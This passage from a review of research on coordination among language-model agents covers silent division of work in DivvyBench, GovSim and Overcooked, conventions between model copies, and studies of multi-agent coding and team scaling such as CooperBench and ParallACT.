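ReAct shows the symmetry trap most clearly. Both agents tend to reach for the same ball, which works for heavy balls but hurts performance on light ones. The three methods that model the partner did better than ReAct on light balls and worse on heavy ones.

The scores on light balls are very low for such an easy task. A single agent would finish in eight steps, so any of these pairs would have done better if one agent had waited. Two agents that each picked a remaining ball at random would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. The models did much worse because their choices were far from random, and after a collision both agents often changed their choices in the same way.

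The theory-of-mind prompt's predictions were mostly right on heavy balls, where ReAct succeeds without predictions, and mostly wrong on light ones. On light balls, a record of the partner's choices did not improve the predictions, which were right 34% of the time at the first step and 31% afterwards. ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds were also right about 30% of the time after the first step, so their extra components for modelling a partner made little difference to accuracy.

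### Reading the scene instead of the partner

Theory of Scene makes no prediction about the partner. Its prompt asks each agent to fill in a few short fields before it acts. After describing the current state, the agent decides whether the work overlaps, so that both agents might take any target, or whether the roles already divide it. Next, it classifies each remaining target:

- A joint target needs everybody at once, so all agents take the first such target in an agreed order.
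- An exclusive target needs one agent, so each takes its own share of the list according to its role.
- A sequential target depends on an earlier step, so each agent works on the stage that belongs to its role.

On a mixed table, the list might have four heavy balls (red, blue, green and yellow) followed by four light ones (orange, purple, pink and brown). Both agents classify red as joint and reach for it together, then do the same with the other three heavy balls. At the fifth step, only light balls remain. The Leader takes orange because it comes first, and the Follower takes purple.

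Yuan and colleagues say that the agents derive this division from the scene. The classification does come from the scene, but the rules for converging and dividing are in the prompt, which is the same for both agents. Theory of Scene is therefore close to a convention agreed in advance, and the model decides only which part of it applies and how to order the list. A cruder rule can do nearly as well on this benchmark. If both agents take the first heavy ball while any remain and then pick light balls at random, they should clear about 98% of light tables, 100% of heavy tables and 95% of mixed tables.

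The agents still need something to tell them apart. With identical role descriptions and no randomness in the model's answers, Theory of Scene cleared the light table in only 0.7% of runs. It succeeded in 93% when the agents were called A0 and A1, and in 100% with the names Leader and Follower. Both pairs of labels contain the same amount of information, but "Leader" probably makes it more obvious who goes first. With identical descriptions and high randomness, the success rate was still only 11%, so designers cannot rely on random sampling to make copies of a model act differently.

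Even with the labels, the agents wasted 15% of their steps on the light table, because they could sensibly divide the list in several ways. If the Leader takes alternate balls while the Follower takes the second half of the list, both reach for the seventh ball at the third step. They can recover because the ball is still there at the next step and they have steps to spare.

### A shared pool and a kitchen

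Two further benchmarks test the method on longer tasks. In GovSim, five agents draw on one stock of fish, pasture or clean water. In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If each agent takes ten tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so they can catch the same amount every month. The stock collapses if it falls below five tons.

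Yuan and colleagues removed the discussion that GovSim normally includes between rounds. Theory of Scene kept the fish stock alive for 85% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 59% for CFD, the best of the other methods, and 32% for the theory-of-mind prompt. Some ReAct agents worked out that the lake recovers if half the fish remain, and took the other half themselves, as if they were fishing alone. Theory-of-mind agents expected the others to take a lot and so took a lot first. Accurate predictions can make matters worse here because every agent's prompt tells it to maximise its own long-term catch, so GovSim measures restraint as well as coordination.

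Theory of Scene also fails in GovSim. When the researchers extended the games to 120 rounds, half of its pasture runs had collapsed by round 12. The agents usually divided the sustainable half of the stock among themselves, but in one round they divided all of it. This kind of mistake ends the game in GovSim, while in DivvyBench it wastes only one step.

The other benchmark is a version of Overcooked with longer recipes, in which two cooks, Chef and Assistant, see the whole kitchen. Theory of Scene delivered 3.7 dishes per game on average, compared with 3.1 for both Hypothetical Minds and the theory-of-mind prompt, and 2.4 for ReAct, the only one of the four that doesn't model the partner. Theory of Scene's lead is smaller than in DivvyBench, and another method did slightly better at two of the six difficulty levels. In Overcooked, a cook who sees its partner carrying an onion already knows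 part of the partner's plan, whereas in DivvyBench both agents choose at the same moment.

The researchers tested what each part of the prompt contributes by removing parts of Theory of Scene and adding parts of it to the theory-of-mind prompt. The table's Overcooked column shows the number of dishes relative to ReAct, adjusted for difficulty.

| Version | Light | Heavy | Mixed | GovSim survival | Overcooked |
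|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% | 85% | 1.67 |
| Without deciding whether work overlaps | 97% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 1.45 |
| Without classifying the targets | 83% | 76% | 18% | 68% | 1.61 |
| Without a record of others' actions | 99% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 1.54 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt | 73% | 87% | 54% | 32% | 1.41 |
| Theory-of-mind prompt with both readings added | 89% | 69% | 79% | 39% | 1.66 |

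Classifying the targets matters most on the mixed table, where success drops to 18% without it. Hiding other agents' past actions made no significant difference to Theory of Scene, so these tasks don't require an agent to watch its partner.

The last row is the most useful for judging theory of mind, because those agents interpret the scene as Theory of Scene agents do but then respond to a prediction of what their partner will do. In Overcooked, they did as well as Theory of Scene agents. On the heavy table task, they did worse than agents given the plain theory-of-mind prompt, probably because each agent went where it expected its partner to go instead of to the first ball on the list.

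Prediction also becomes harder as teams grow. With 100 agents in GovSim, Hypothetical Minds tried to predict 92 of the other 99, and its answers became so long that 48% of its decisions were cut off or unreadable. ProAgent predicted only six of the others and had almost no information about the rest.

### Other models and unequal views

A method that does poorly with one model can do well with another. ReAct cleared the light table in 41% of runs with the main Qwen model and in 93% with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Hypothetical Minds was the best of the six rival methods with Google's Gemma-4-26B but second to last with GPT-OSS-20B. Theory of Scene averaged at least 98% with all four models Yuan and colleagues tried.

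They also paired the main model with other models. The theory-of-mind prompt's score rose from 71% to 84% with Gemma as the partner, which fits the idea that predicting a teammate is more useful if the teammate isn't a copy. It fell to 66% with a smaller Qwen model. Theory of Scene scored 100% and 98% in these pairings. It also averaged 97% when its partner used ReAct, which lacks the instructions for dividing the work. This is evidence that only one agent needs to follow the method's rules, at least when the partner has fairly predictable habits and the pair has steps to spare.

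Giving the agents different views did more damage. The researchers reversed the order of one agent's list and told both agents that their lists might differ. ReAct's success on light balls rose from 41% to 95%, because each agent took the top ball on its own list and these were now different balls. On heavy balls, ReAct's success fell from 97% to 0%, and the theory-of-mind prompt's fell from 87% to 1%. Much of the earlier success on heavy balls had therefore come from both agents reading the same list from the top.

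Theory of Scene still scored 99% on light balls and scored 93% on heavy ones, but fell to 83% on the mixed table. When the lists differed, the agents often sorted the balls by name, which gave both the same order. They did this in about 62% of decisions with a reversed list and 65% with a shuffled one.

This is still a mild form of inequality, since both agents can see all eight balls and know which are heavy. Under true partial observability, one agent may not know that a ball exists. Theory of Scene does not address targets that only one agent can see, and the researchers did not test that case.

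The tests also cover a narrow range of tasks and models. The 150 runs per setting are 50 repetitions on each of three fixed lists, so they measure randomness in the model's answers much better than variety in the tasks. The largest model had 35 billion parameters and ran without its reasoning mode, so it is unclear how the leading commercial models would do. They might solve DivvyBench unaided, although longer reasoning has not reliably helped models in other tests without messages.

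### Finding the same focal point

Even on heavy balls, where an option that stands out ought to help, agents succeeded 42% of the time with the focal-point prompt, compared with 97% with ReAct. Aharon and colleagues, who devised the prompt, are far more optimistic about models' ability to coordinate without communicating.

More than 20 models answered the multiple-choice questions from two human experiments, in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with the answers shuffled. The models outscored people when simply picking an answer, but not when trying to coordinate, where they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People drew on culture and shared experience, while the models tended to choose options in the middle of a range.

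The two sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. Models agree most when they answer by habit, and ReAct's habit of taking the first ball works perfectly on heavy balls. Asking which ball stands out makes the model judge instead, and when eight balls all have different colours, it has no good reason to prefer one. Aharon and colleagues also found that telling models to choose what is most salient to humans had little effect.

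Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option worked much better, and brought them level with or ahead of people in both experiments. Using models from one family also helped, but more reasoning did not. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote a longer and longer justification and then chose the first option in the list, which is useless when each player's list is in a different order.

A second game, the Bargaining Table, shows that an agent can protect its own score while its partner scores poorly. A model and a person each assign every disk in a set to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both receive a penalty. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each earned about 28.5 points on average. Their human partners, whose choices had been recorded earlier, earned 19 points with the smaller model and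 32 with the larger one.

All these players see the same options. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when players know different things about each other. Two agents each play a character with a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four. If one is a baker and the other a pilot, the list might be "flour", which suits the baker, "runway", which suits the pilot, "uniform", which loosely suits both, and "house", which is unrelated to either.

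The prompts tell both players, a baker and a pilot, who knows the other's profession. If both know, the natural choice is "uniform". If only the baker knows, the pilot can't work out "flour" or "uniform", so the baker should choose "runway" and the pilot should expect this. If neither knows, the researchers expect both to choose "house".

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases. The other 13 models, most of them small, did much worse. When only one player knew both professions, most pairs made the expected choice in about 20% to 30% of games, usually because the informed player did not account for its partner being uninformed. When neither player knew, most models matched on "house" or its equivalent in 10% to 30% of games when prompted to think about the partner, and hardly ever with the other prompts. Gemini also struggled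 in this case without that prompt.

Prompting for theory of mind helped here, while it often hurt in DivvyBench. "Runway" is the right answer because of what the pilot doesn't know, which can't be learned from the four words alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that silent agents do better by reasoning about the scene they share than by predicting one another. Their evidence supports this when agents share the scene completely. When agents know different things, each has to work out what the other could choose, although a good prompt might turn that into a rule too, such as going with whatever the less informed player would pick.

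### Copies and arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues tested whether an agent coordinates easily with a partner it knows to be its copy, since it could predict the partner by asking itself what it would do. They used the game where Alice can either give up five points to show Bob whether an animal is a cat or a dog, or signal with a light that has no agreed meaning. When GPT-5.2 played Alice without being told that Bob was a copy, it revealed the animal about 75% of the time. When told that Bob was an identical instance, it did so only 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light.

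GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both cats and dogs, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had revealed the animal more than 95% of the time, which is the right strategy without a convention. After the same hint, they revealed it only about half the time when it was a dog. The models seem to have assumed that copies share a natural convention, and then failed to use one consistently.

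This may have affected DivvyBench too. Its prompts tell both agents that they reason in exactly the same way and differ only in their role label. Every method received this line, so the comparison is fair. The six rival methods might have scored differently without it, but nobody has reported testing this.

Unlike the other models, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it could coordinate with itself, but this convention failed when it was paired with a different model. More capable models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 revealed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

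Hayler and colleagues' remedy is CFD, an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. It tells the agent to check whether it is relying on a signal that could equally well mean the opposite, or on roles that the players could swap, and if so to choose something else. With this instruction in their prompts, agents consistently paid to reveal the animal. CFD reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of nine small games and GPT-5.2's in five.

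In DivvyBench, the same instruction averaged only 53%. Yuan and colleagues say its agents never commit because any division of light balls could be reversed. For example, the Leader could take either the first or the second half of the list. Theory of Scene relies on the kind of reversible rule that CFD forbids.

Both pieces of advice make sense for the games they come from. The cat and dog game has a safe alternative, and a wrong guess loses ten points with no second chance. DivvyBench has no safe way to divide the balls, but a collision wastes one step and the pair can try again. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their instruction can be too cautious in games where players could form a convention while playing.

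They also show why a rule such as sorting by name can fail when agents come from independent developers. Some models reasoned that "cat" comes before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a light that is on should mean a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a light that is off should mean a cat. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an alphabetical rule gives the opposite answer. Theory of Scene's agents did not have this problem because they all read the balls' names in one language.

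These alphabetical rules came from code agents, which write their whole strategy as a program before the game starts. Hayler and colleagues found them more prone to brittle conventions than agents that reason at every move. One of their games offers two levers, one worth slightly more and the other marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a strategy that chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more. Either choice is defensible, but the two programs would fail to coordinate every time.

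Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, reached a much more favourable conclusion in the same month, and Chirra worked on both studies. Their coding agents also write strategies as programs, but then refine each program by having it play with itself. The agents achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on two benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Hanabi, once they had the conventions that human players use, they beat earlier methods when paired with an existing bot. Refinement may explain part of the difference between the studies, although self-play can also strengthen habits that other partners don't share. The games differ too, and a longer game gives partners more chances to recover than a single flash of a light does.

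### Groups that guess a number

The tests so far involve pairs or small teams. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten agents. Each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

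Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents search in the same way. They each start at 25, for a total of 250, then try 12, 18, 15, 13 and finally 14, with the last two guesses giving totals of 130 and 140. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can't reach 137 unless some guess 13 while others guess 14. This is a milder version of the light-ball problem, because the agents don't all have to act differently.

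Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the first, all agents had the same instructions. In the second, each agent had its own personality and background. In the third, agents also had a prompt to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing. Agents with personalities settled into more distinct patterns of guessing, and those with the extra prompt did so even more. Groups with the extra prompt also moved together towards the target more stably.

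Riedl's result appears compatible with Yuan and colleagues' argument that theory of mind cannot separate identical agents. Riedl's agents already differed because they had been given personalities, and the prompt seems to have widened that difference. No condition used the prompt without personalities, which would have tested Yuan and colleagues' claim directly.

The evidence that the prompt changes how agents behave is stronger than the evidence that it makes groups succeed. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number. An indirect benefit, in which the prompt helps by making the agents' guesses more complementary, fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. But Riedl reports higher success with personalities and with the prompt for three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3.

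Reasoning about others could also stop a group from acting. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in loops, trying to reconcile their own search with feedback that depended on what nine other agents were doing, and never finished.

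## Experiments that add or remove the message channel

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether letting agents talk could help a failing team succeed. They ran pairs of coding agents with and without a message channel. Both groups also gave the whole task to a single agent, so their results show how much a team loses by splitting the work and how much of that loss the agents recover by exchanging messages.

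### Two features in one library

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CooperBench*, a set of 652 two-agent tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. For each starting version of a library, they wrote a pool of two to 12 features that developers might want at the same time. Any two features from one pool make a task, with one feature for each agent. In one task, both agents have to change the code that saves images, one to keep the images editable and the other to add a backup.

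The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and they are compatible, since for each pool the researchers wrote one solution that passes every feature's tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict.

Each agent reads only its own feature and can take up to 100 actions in its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the software puts the message into the partner's next prompt, so neither agent has to check an inbox. The prompt warns the agents that their work will have to merge and tells them to agree on exactly which lines each will edit.

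When both agents have finished, a program merges their work with Git. If the result fails the tests, the program keeps both agents' versions of every conflicting passage. If that also fails, a small language model trained to resolve merge conflicts edits the code. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes both features' tests.

The table shows the share of tasks in which both features worked. The last two columns count only the tasks that passed after the first step, the ordinary Git merge.

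| Model | One agent, both features | Silent pair | Pair with messages | Silent pair, Git only | Pair with messages, Git only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% | 14% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% | 12% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 15% | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

With the two strongest models, pairs of agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, while one agent doing both jobs succeeded on nearly half. Messaging made no significant difference to the pairs' success with any model. The researchers had expected it to help, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from the university where most of them work.

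Messages did reduce merge conflicts with four of the five models, and with plain Git merging they raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 14% to 20%. The advantage disappears when the merge keeps both versions of a disputed passage, because this repairs many of the same conflicts. That step alone raises the success rate of silent GPT-5 pairs from 14% to 27%. The agents were therefore using messages largely to do what a simple merging rule can do. A project that relies on plain Git and has nobody to sort out conflicts would probably gain something from letting agents talk, but would still do better with one agent.

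The gap between one agent and two was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. It has to narrow somewhat on the hardest tasks, because when no single agent can solve a task, a pair can't do worse.

In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop is expected if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. If features fail independently and at the same rate, the two-agent result implies that four features would all work about 47% of the time. The observed 30% is well below that, so adding agents seems to make each one's work less likely to fit. However, none of the three percentages is a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the team sizes may not have faced the same tasks. The experiment also did not include a single agent building three or four features, and that agent might have struggled too.

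### Newer models and human pairs

*Relic* (2026), which presents a way of organising teams of agents, reports results on 47 of the CooperBench pairs for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025. One agent given both features succeeded on 26 pairs and two ordinary partners on 13, so using two agents again halved the number of successes. Two agents organised by Relic's method succeeded on 28, but 47 pairs are too few to show that they did better than one agent.

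On a cleaned-up version of the full benchmark with 469 tasks, Relic's pair succeeded on 79%, compared with 59% for the best earlier team of equal partners and 74% for the best earlier team with a leader. These rates are much higher than the original ones, but the comparison includes no agent working alone, so it doesn't show whether any of the teams overcame the loss from dividing the work. It also doesn't isolate the effect of messages, because Relic changes how the team is organised as well as whether its members can talk. The 47 pairs do show that two agents can split a job without losing half their success.

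Khatua and colleagues added a comparison with people to the version of their paper for the October 2026 COLM conference. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three in ten. The researchers conclude that the overhead of splitting the work is not the root cause of the agents' failures. The tasks can clearly be divided, but the human pairs also did far better than GPT-5 alone, so some of their lead over the agents may come from programming skill.

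Their other new comparison controls for skill more directly by counting only pairs of features where each agent can write its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed on roughly half of these pairs. Ordinary programming errors may explain a few of the failures, since an agent that got a feature right once can get it wrong the next time, but they are unlikely to explain a failure rate that high.

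### Requirements that clash or depend on each other

Agents in CooperBench are told that they have a partner and must coordinate, whereas an agent in ParallACT, a benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, may not know that a partner exists. Each of ParallACT's 155 tasks combines a requirement from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of programming problems, with a second requirement that affects the same code and was written by the researchers or a language model.

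In 85 conflicting tasks, the two requirements call for incompatible edits to the same passage, like the two sort orders in the earlier example. In one, both agents edit a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a variable name is valid. One agent has to make it reject accented letters and reserved words such as `True`, and the other has to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. The first agent replaces the body of the function while the second adds an option to the old body, so the edits work separately but conflict when merged.

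In 70 complementary tasks, the agents' changes depend on each other. For example, one agent has to make a security scanner recognise a type of network switch, and the other has to make it choose the right software names for that switch. With only the first change, the scanner chooses the wrong names, and the second change has no effect on its own.

The researchers checked that each task needs coordination. For a conflicting task, each model solution must pass its own tests, but combining the two must fail, whether with Git or by simply applying both, and a solution written with both requirements in mind must pass. For a complementary task, either solution alone must fail the shared test and the two together must pass. The first check removes the kind of task on which CooperBench's merging rule did well. It also means that ParallACT measures how agents handle a clash once it arises, but not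 how often clashes arise in ordinary work.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the tasks, 50 conflicting and 35 complementary. The researchers also ran all 155 tasks on six other set-ups, which paired each of three open models (Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) with each of two programs for running coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table gives joint success, with the six set-ups averaged. The researchers count a parallel run as successful if any of three merging methods, one of which uses a trained model, produces code that passes.

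| How the agents worked | Opus 4.8, conflicting | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, conflicting | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, aware but silent | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
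| Announced plans in a shared file | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Announced plans in private inboxes | 32% | 77% | 28% | 64% |
| Messages plus the partner's requirement | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

With free messaging, agents could write and read messages whenever they liked. With plan announcements, agents were instructed to state each change and settle any disagreement with their partner before making the change. In both cases, agents had to fetch their messages themselves, unlike in CooperBench.

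### What splitting the work costs

On conflicting tasks, a single Opus agent succeeded 62% of the time, while pairs of Opus agents that didn't know about each other succeeded 16% of the time. Programming ability does not explain the drop. When the researchers tested each agent's work separately, the first agent's code passed its tests in 68% of tasks, the second's in 92%, and at least one of them passed in 98%. Both must therefore have passed in 62% of tasks, the same as the single agent's success rate, but about three quarters of those pairs of working halves could not be combined.

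The researchers also let agents run the tests while they worked, which removes most programming errors. One agent with both requirements and all the tests solved 98% of the conflicting tasks. When two unaware agents each had the tests for their own requirement, each agent's code passed 98% of the time, but the combined code passed only 38% of the time. The open models had similar results, with 96% for one agent and 32% for pairs.

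Unaware pairs lost less on complementary tasks, falling from 86% to 57% with Opus. On these tasks, two agents may choose the same name or data format by chance or habit, and neither has to overwrite the other's work. Agents that edit the same passage in different ways usually produce conflicting changes.

Dividing the work also lowers success rates when one agent knows both requirements. In another condition, that agent had to hand each requirement to a subagent and write no code itself. Opus then solved 58% of conflicting tasks and 77% of complementary ones, while the open models fell further, to 46% and 59%. The orchestrator's briefs may therefore be worse than the two original requirements given together, even though having an orchestrator seems to remove the need for guessing.

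Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the performance lost when they worked in parallel. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, Opus succeeded on 54% of conflicting tasks, and the open models matched their single-agent rate of 60%. The agents exchanged no messages, and the second saw the first one's code but not its requirement. This is strong evidence for letting agents see each other's work, although the second agent may simply have avoided breaking existing code, without inferring anything about the first agent's intentions.

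Opus did no better when the agents had more chances to see each other's work. It scored 50% and 80% when they alternated for four turns, and 50% and 77% when the second agent saw a history of the first one's edits. The open models solved 60% of conflicting tasks when the agent with the original SWE-Bench Pro requirement went first and 46% when it went second, perhaps because that agent often replaces more of the existing code.

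### What messages recover

The fair comparison for pairs with a channel is with pairs that were aware of each other but silent. With Opus, the silent pairs succeeded on 26% of conflicting tasks. Pairs that exchanged free messages in a shared file succeeded on 20%. Pairs that announced their plans through private inboxes succeeded on 32%, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 50 from the silent pairs. The inbox pairs did significantly better than the unaware pairs on conflicting tasks, but this is weak evidence because it is one modest result among many such comparisons.

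The results for the open models are clearer because they cover six set-ups and more tasks. Knowing about a partner didn't help on conflicting tasks. Adding messages raised success by about five points on those tasks and eight on complementary ones, and announcing plans gave similar gains. When the results from all six set-ups were combined, the gains were too consistent to be chance. Private inboxes were no better than the shared file.

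Messages should help more when agents need to agree on an interface, since a single sentence such as "the function returns a list of names" can settle it. In the security scanner task, the Opus pair failed when the agents didn't know about each other, because the second agent wrote its own code for recognising the switch, which overlapped with the first agent's. The pair passed in every condition where they did know about each other. A sentence isn't enough when agents have to rewrite one function to meet two requirements, because either one agent has to do both jobs or each has to leave room for code that the other hasn't written yet.

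CooperBench found no benefit from messages and ParallACT found a small one, but the two results are fairly consistent. In CooperBench, a merging rule had already repaired many of the conflicts that messages would have prevented. ParallACT excluded tasks that simple merging could repair, which left more conflicts for messages to prevent. In both experiments, agents with a message channel still did far worse than a single agent when their edits clashed.

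### Giving each agent its partner's requirement

Agents in the messaging conditions start with half the information and have to ask for the rest. To test how much this matters, Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent its partner's requirement word for word, a message channel, and an instruction to communicate and solve both problems together. They call this the communication oracle because in practice nobody would have collected both requirements in advance.

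When both agents knew the whole job from the start, Opus pairs succeeded on 56% of conflicting tasks and 83% of complementary ones, close to the single agent's 62% and 86%. Splitting the work between two agents therefore did not by itself lower success much. The large loss came from each agent starting with only half of the information.

An agent in the ordinary messaging condition could easily have obtained that half. One message containing each requirement would have put both agents in nearly the same position as the communication oracle. Yet the best messaging condition reached only 32%, 24 points below the oracle. The agents either shared too little of what they knew, shared it too late, or failed to act on it. Finding out which requires reading their logs.

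Two features of this condition make teamwork look more effective than it is. In 15% of the conversations, one agent withdrew and the other wrote code for both requirements, so a single agent was effectively doing the work. The instruction to solve both problems together may also have helped, since agents in the ordinary pairs were responsible only for their own requirement.

A version with both requirements and no message channel would have shown whether agents that know each other's goals can divide the work by inference or fall into the symmetry trap. Without it, it is unclear how much of the 56% depends on talking.

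### How well the result carries over

The open models show the main pattern in every set-up. On conflicting tasks, one agent succeeded in 46% to 71% of cases and unaware pairs in 12% to 26%. The benefit of knowing the partner's requirement varied more. In Codex, DeepSeek pairs with this knowledge reached 61%, close to the 68% of a single DeepSeek agent, while GLM pairs reached only 33%, compared with 60% for a single GLM agent. On complementary tasks, knowing the partner's requirement brought the average to 71%, about the same as one agent.

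Seventy of the tasks come from a later, revised version of SWE-Bench Pro and are harder. On conflicting tasks, the open models' single-agent success rate was 72% for the older tasks and 43% for the newer ones. Unaware pairs did far worse than single agents on both sets. Opus ran only on the older tasks, which is one reason not to compare its figures directly with the open models'.

Tasks written by people may also be harder for pairs than those written by a model. On the 12 human-written conflicting tasks that Opus attempted, it solved none in the unaware condition and at most one with any form of messaging. On the 38 model-written ones, it solved 21% in the unaware condition and up to 39% with messages. Twelve tasks are too few to rely on, but the difference suggests that real clashes between developers may be harder than the averages indicate.

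### Teams working on one shared task

Coding pairs have to produce one piece of code from two private requirements. Many teams instead work on a single question that every member can see, and the results there are different. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

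In the first kind of team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the second, every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds until they reach a consensus. The third has an orchestrator, and the fourth has an orchestrator plus some messages between workers. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and gave each team the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each team member had fewer. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

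Comparing the silent team with the team that talks separates the effect of dividing a task from the effect of messages. The table gives average success on four of the benchmarks. Some figures were calculated by applying the percentage change that Kim and colleagues report to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | One agent | Silent team | Team of equals that talks | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
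| Finance Agent (junior analyst's research) | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

On the finance tasks, dividing the work among several agents improved performance by about 20 points, and letting them talk added another six. Several agents can look at news, company filings and other sources at once, whereas a single agent goes through them in sequence and runs out of steps before it has looked at enough.

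Splitting the work among agents lowered scores by seven points on the office tasks and 11 on the web tasks. Talking raised them by slightly more than that, so the talking teams finished about three points ahead of a single agent. In Minecraft, splitting up lowered scores by 40 points and talking recovered only 16. A single agent can make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting had to be done by a particular agent. The team used up its limited steps coordinating work that needed little coordination.

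Teams that talked beat silent teams on all four benchmarks, but this doesn't necessarily contradict CooperBench. The talking teams checked one another's answers and agreed on one, while the silent team's program combined all the answers, including the mistakes. A silent team that voted on its answers might have closed much of the gap. The agents were also exchanging facts and arguments about a shared question. They didn't need to discover one another's private goals, so the result is little evidence about whether messages are good for sharing intentions.

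Results on the other two benchmarks were less encouraging. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 2% to 15% of its score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the silent team did 2% better than one agent and the team with an orchestrator did 19% worse. Each model attempted only 20 tasks on each of these two benchmarks, so the smaller differences mean little.

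Kim and colleagues found that the single agent's score was the best predictor of whether a team would help. When one agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make results worse, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. In the journal version, they report that this threshold predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of the cases they checked on the last two benchmarks. They present it as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a general law.

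The rule does not fit CooperBench very well. Qwen3-Instruct solved only 6% of the tasks alone, which left plenty of room for a second agent to help, but pairs did worse. The rule comes from tasks in which every agent can work on the whole problem, so a team can succeed even if one agent fails. In CooperBench, each agent has to get its own half right, and neither can make up for the other's mistakes, at least not without knowing what the other half is. Workbench is a smaller exception in the opposite direction, because the talking team slightly beat a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

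### Two halves of a maze

In some tasks, two agents have to talk because neither can succeed alone. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on mazes drawn as 6×6 grids of characters. Two copies of a model each received a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could describe their maps however they liked, but had to agree on every move before making it, and had up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the agreed route from the conversation.

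A separate test used a single agent, which solved the maze first with the full map and then with both half-maps. The difference between these two scores measures how much performance is lost in combining scattered information. The difference between one agent with both half-maps and two agents with one each measures how much is lost in doing so through conversation.

Davidson and colleagues score a route by how much of the distance to the goal it covers. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents' last valid position is two steps from the goal, the route scores 6/8, or 0.75. A route that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

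With the full map, about half the models scored almost perfectly. Splitting the map significantly lowered the scores of about a third of the models, so most could combine the two halves well enough on their own. Almost every model then did reliably worse when working with a copy of itself. Some of the steepest drops were in small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5 collaborated much better than GPT-5 nano, and Gemini 2.5 Pro better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

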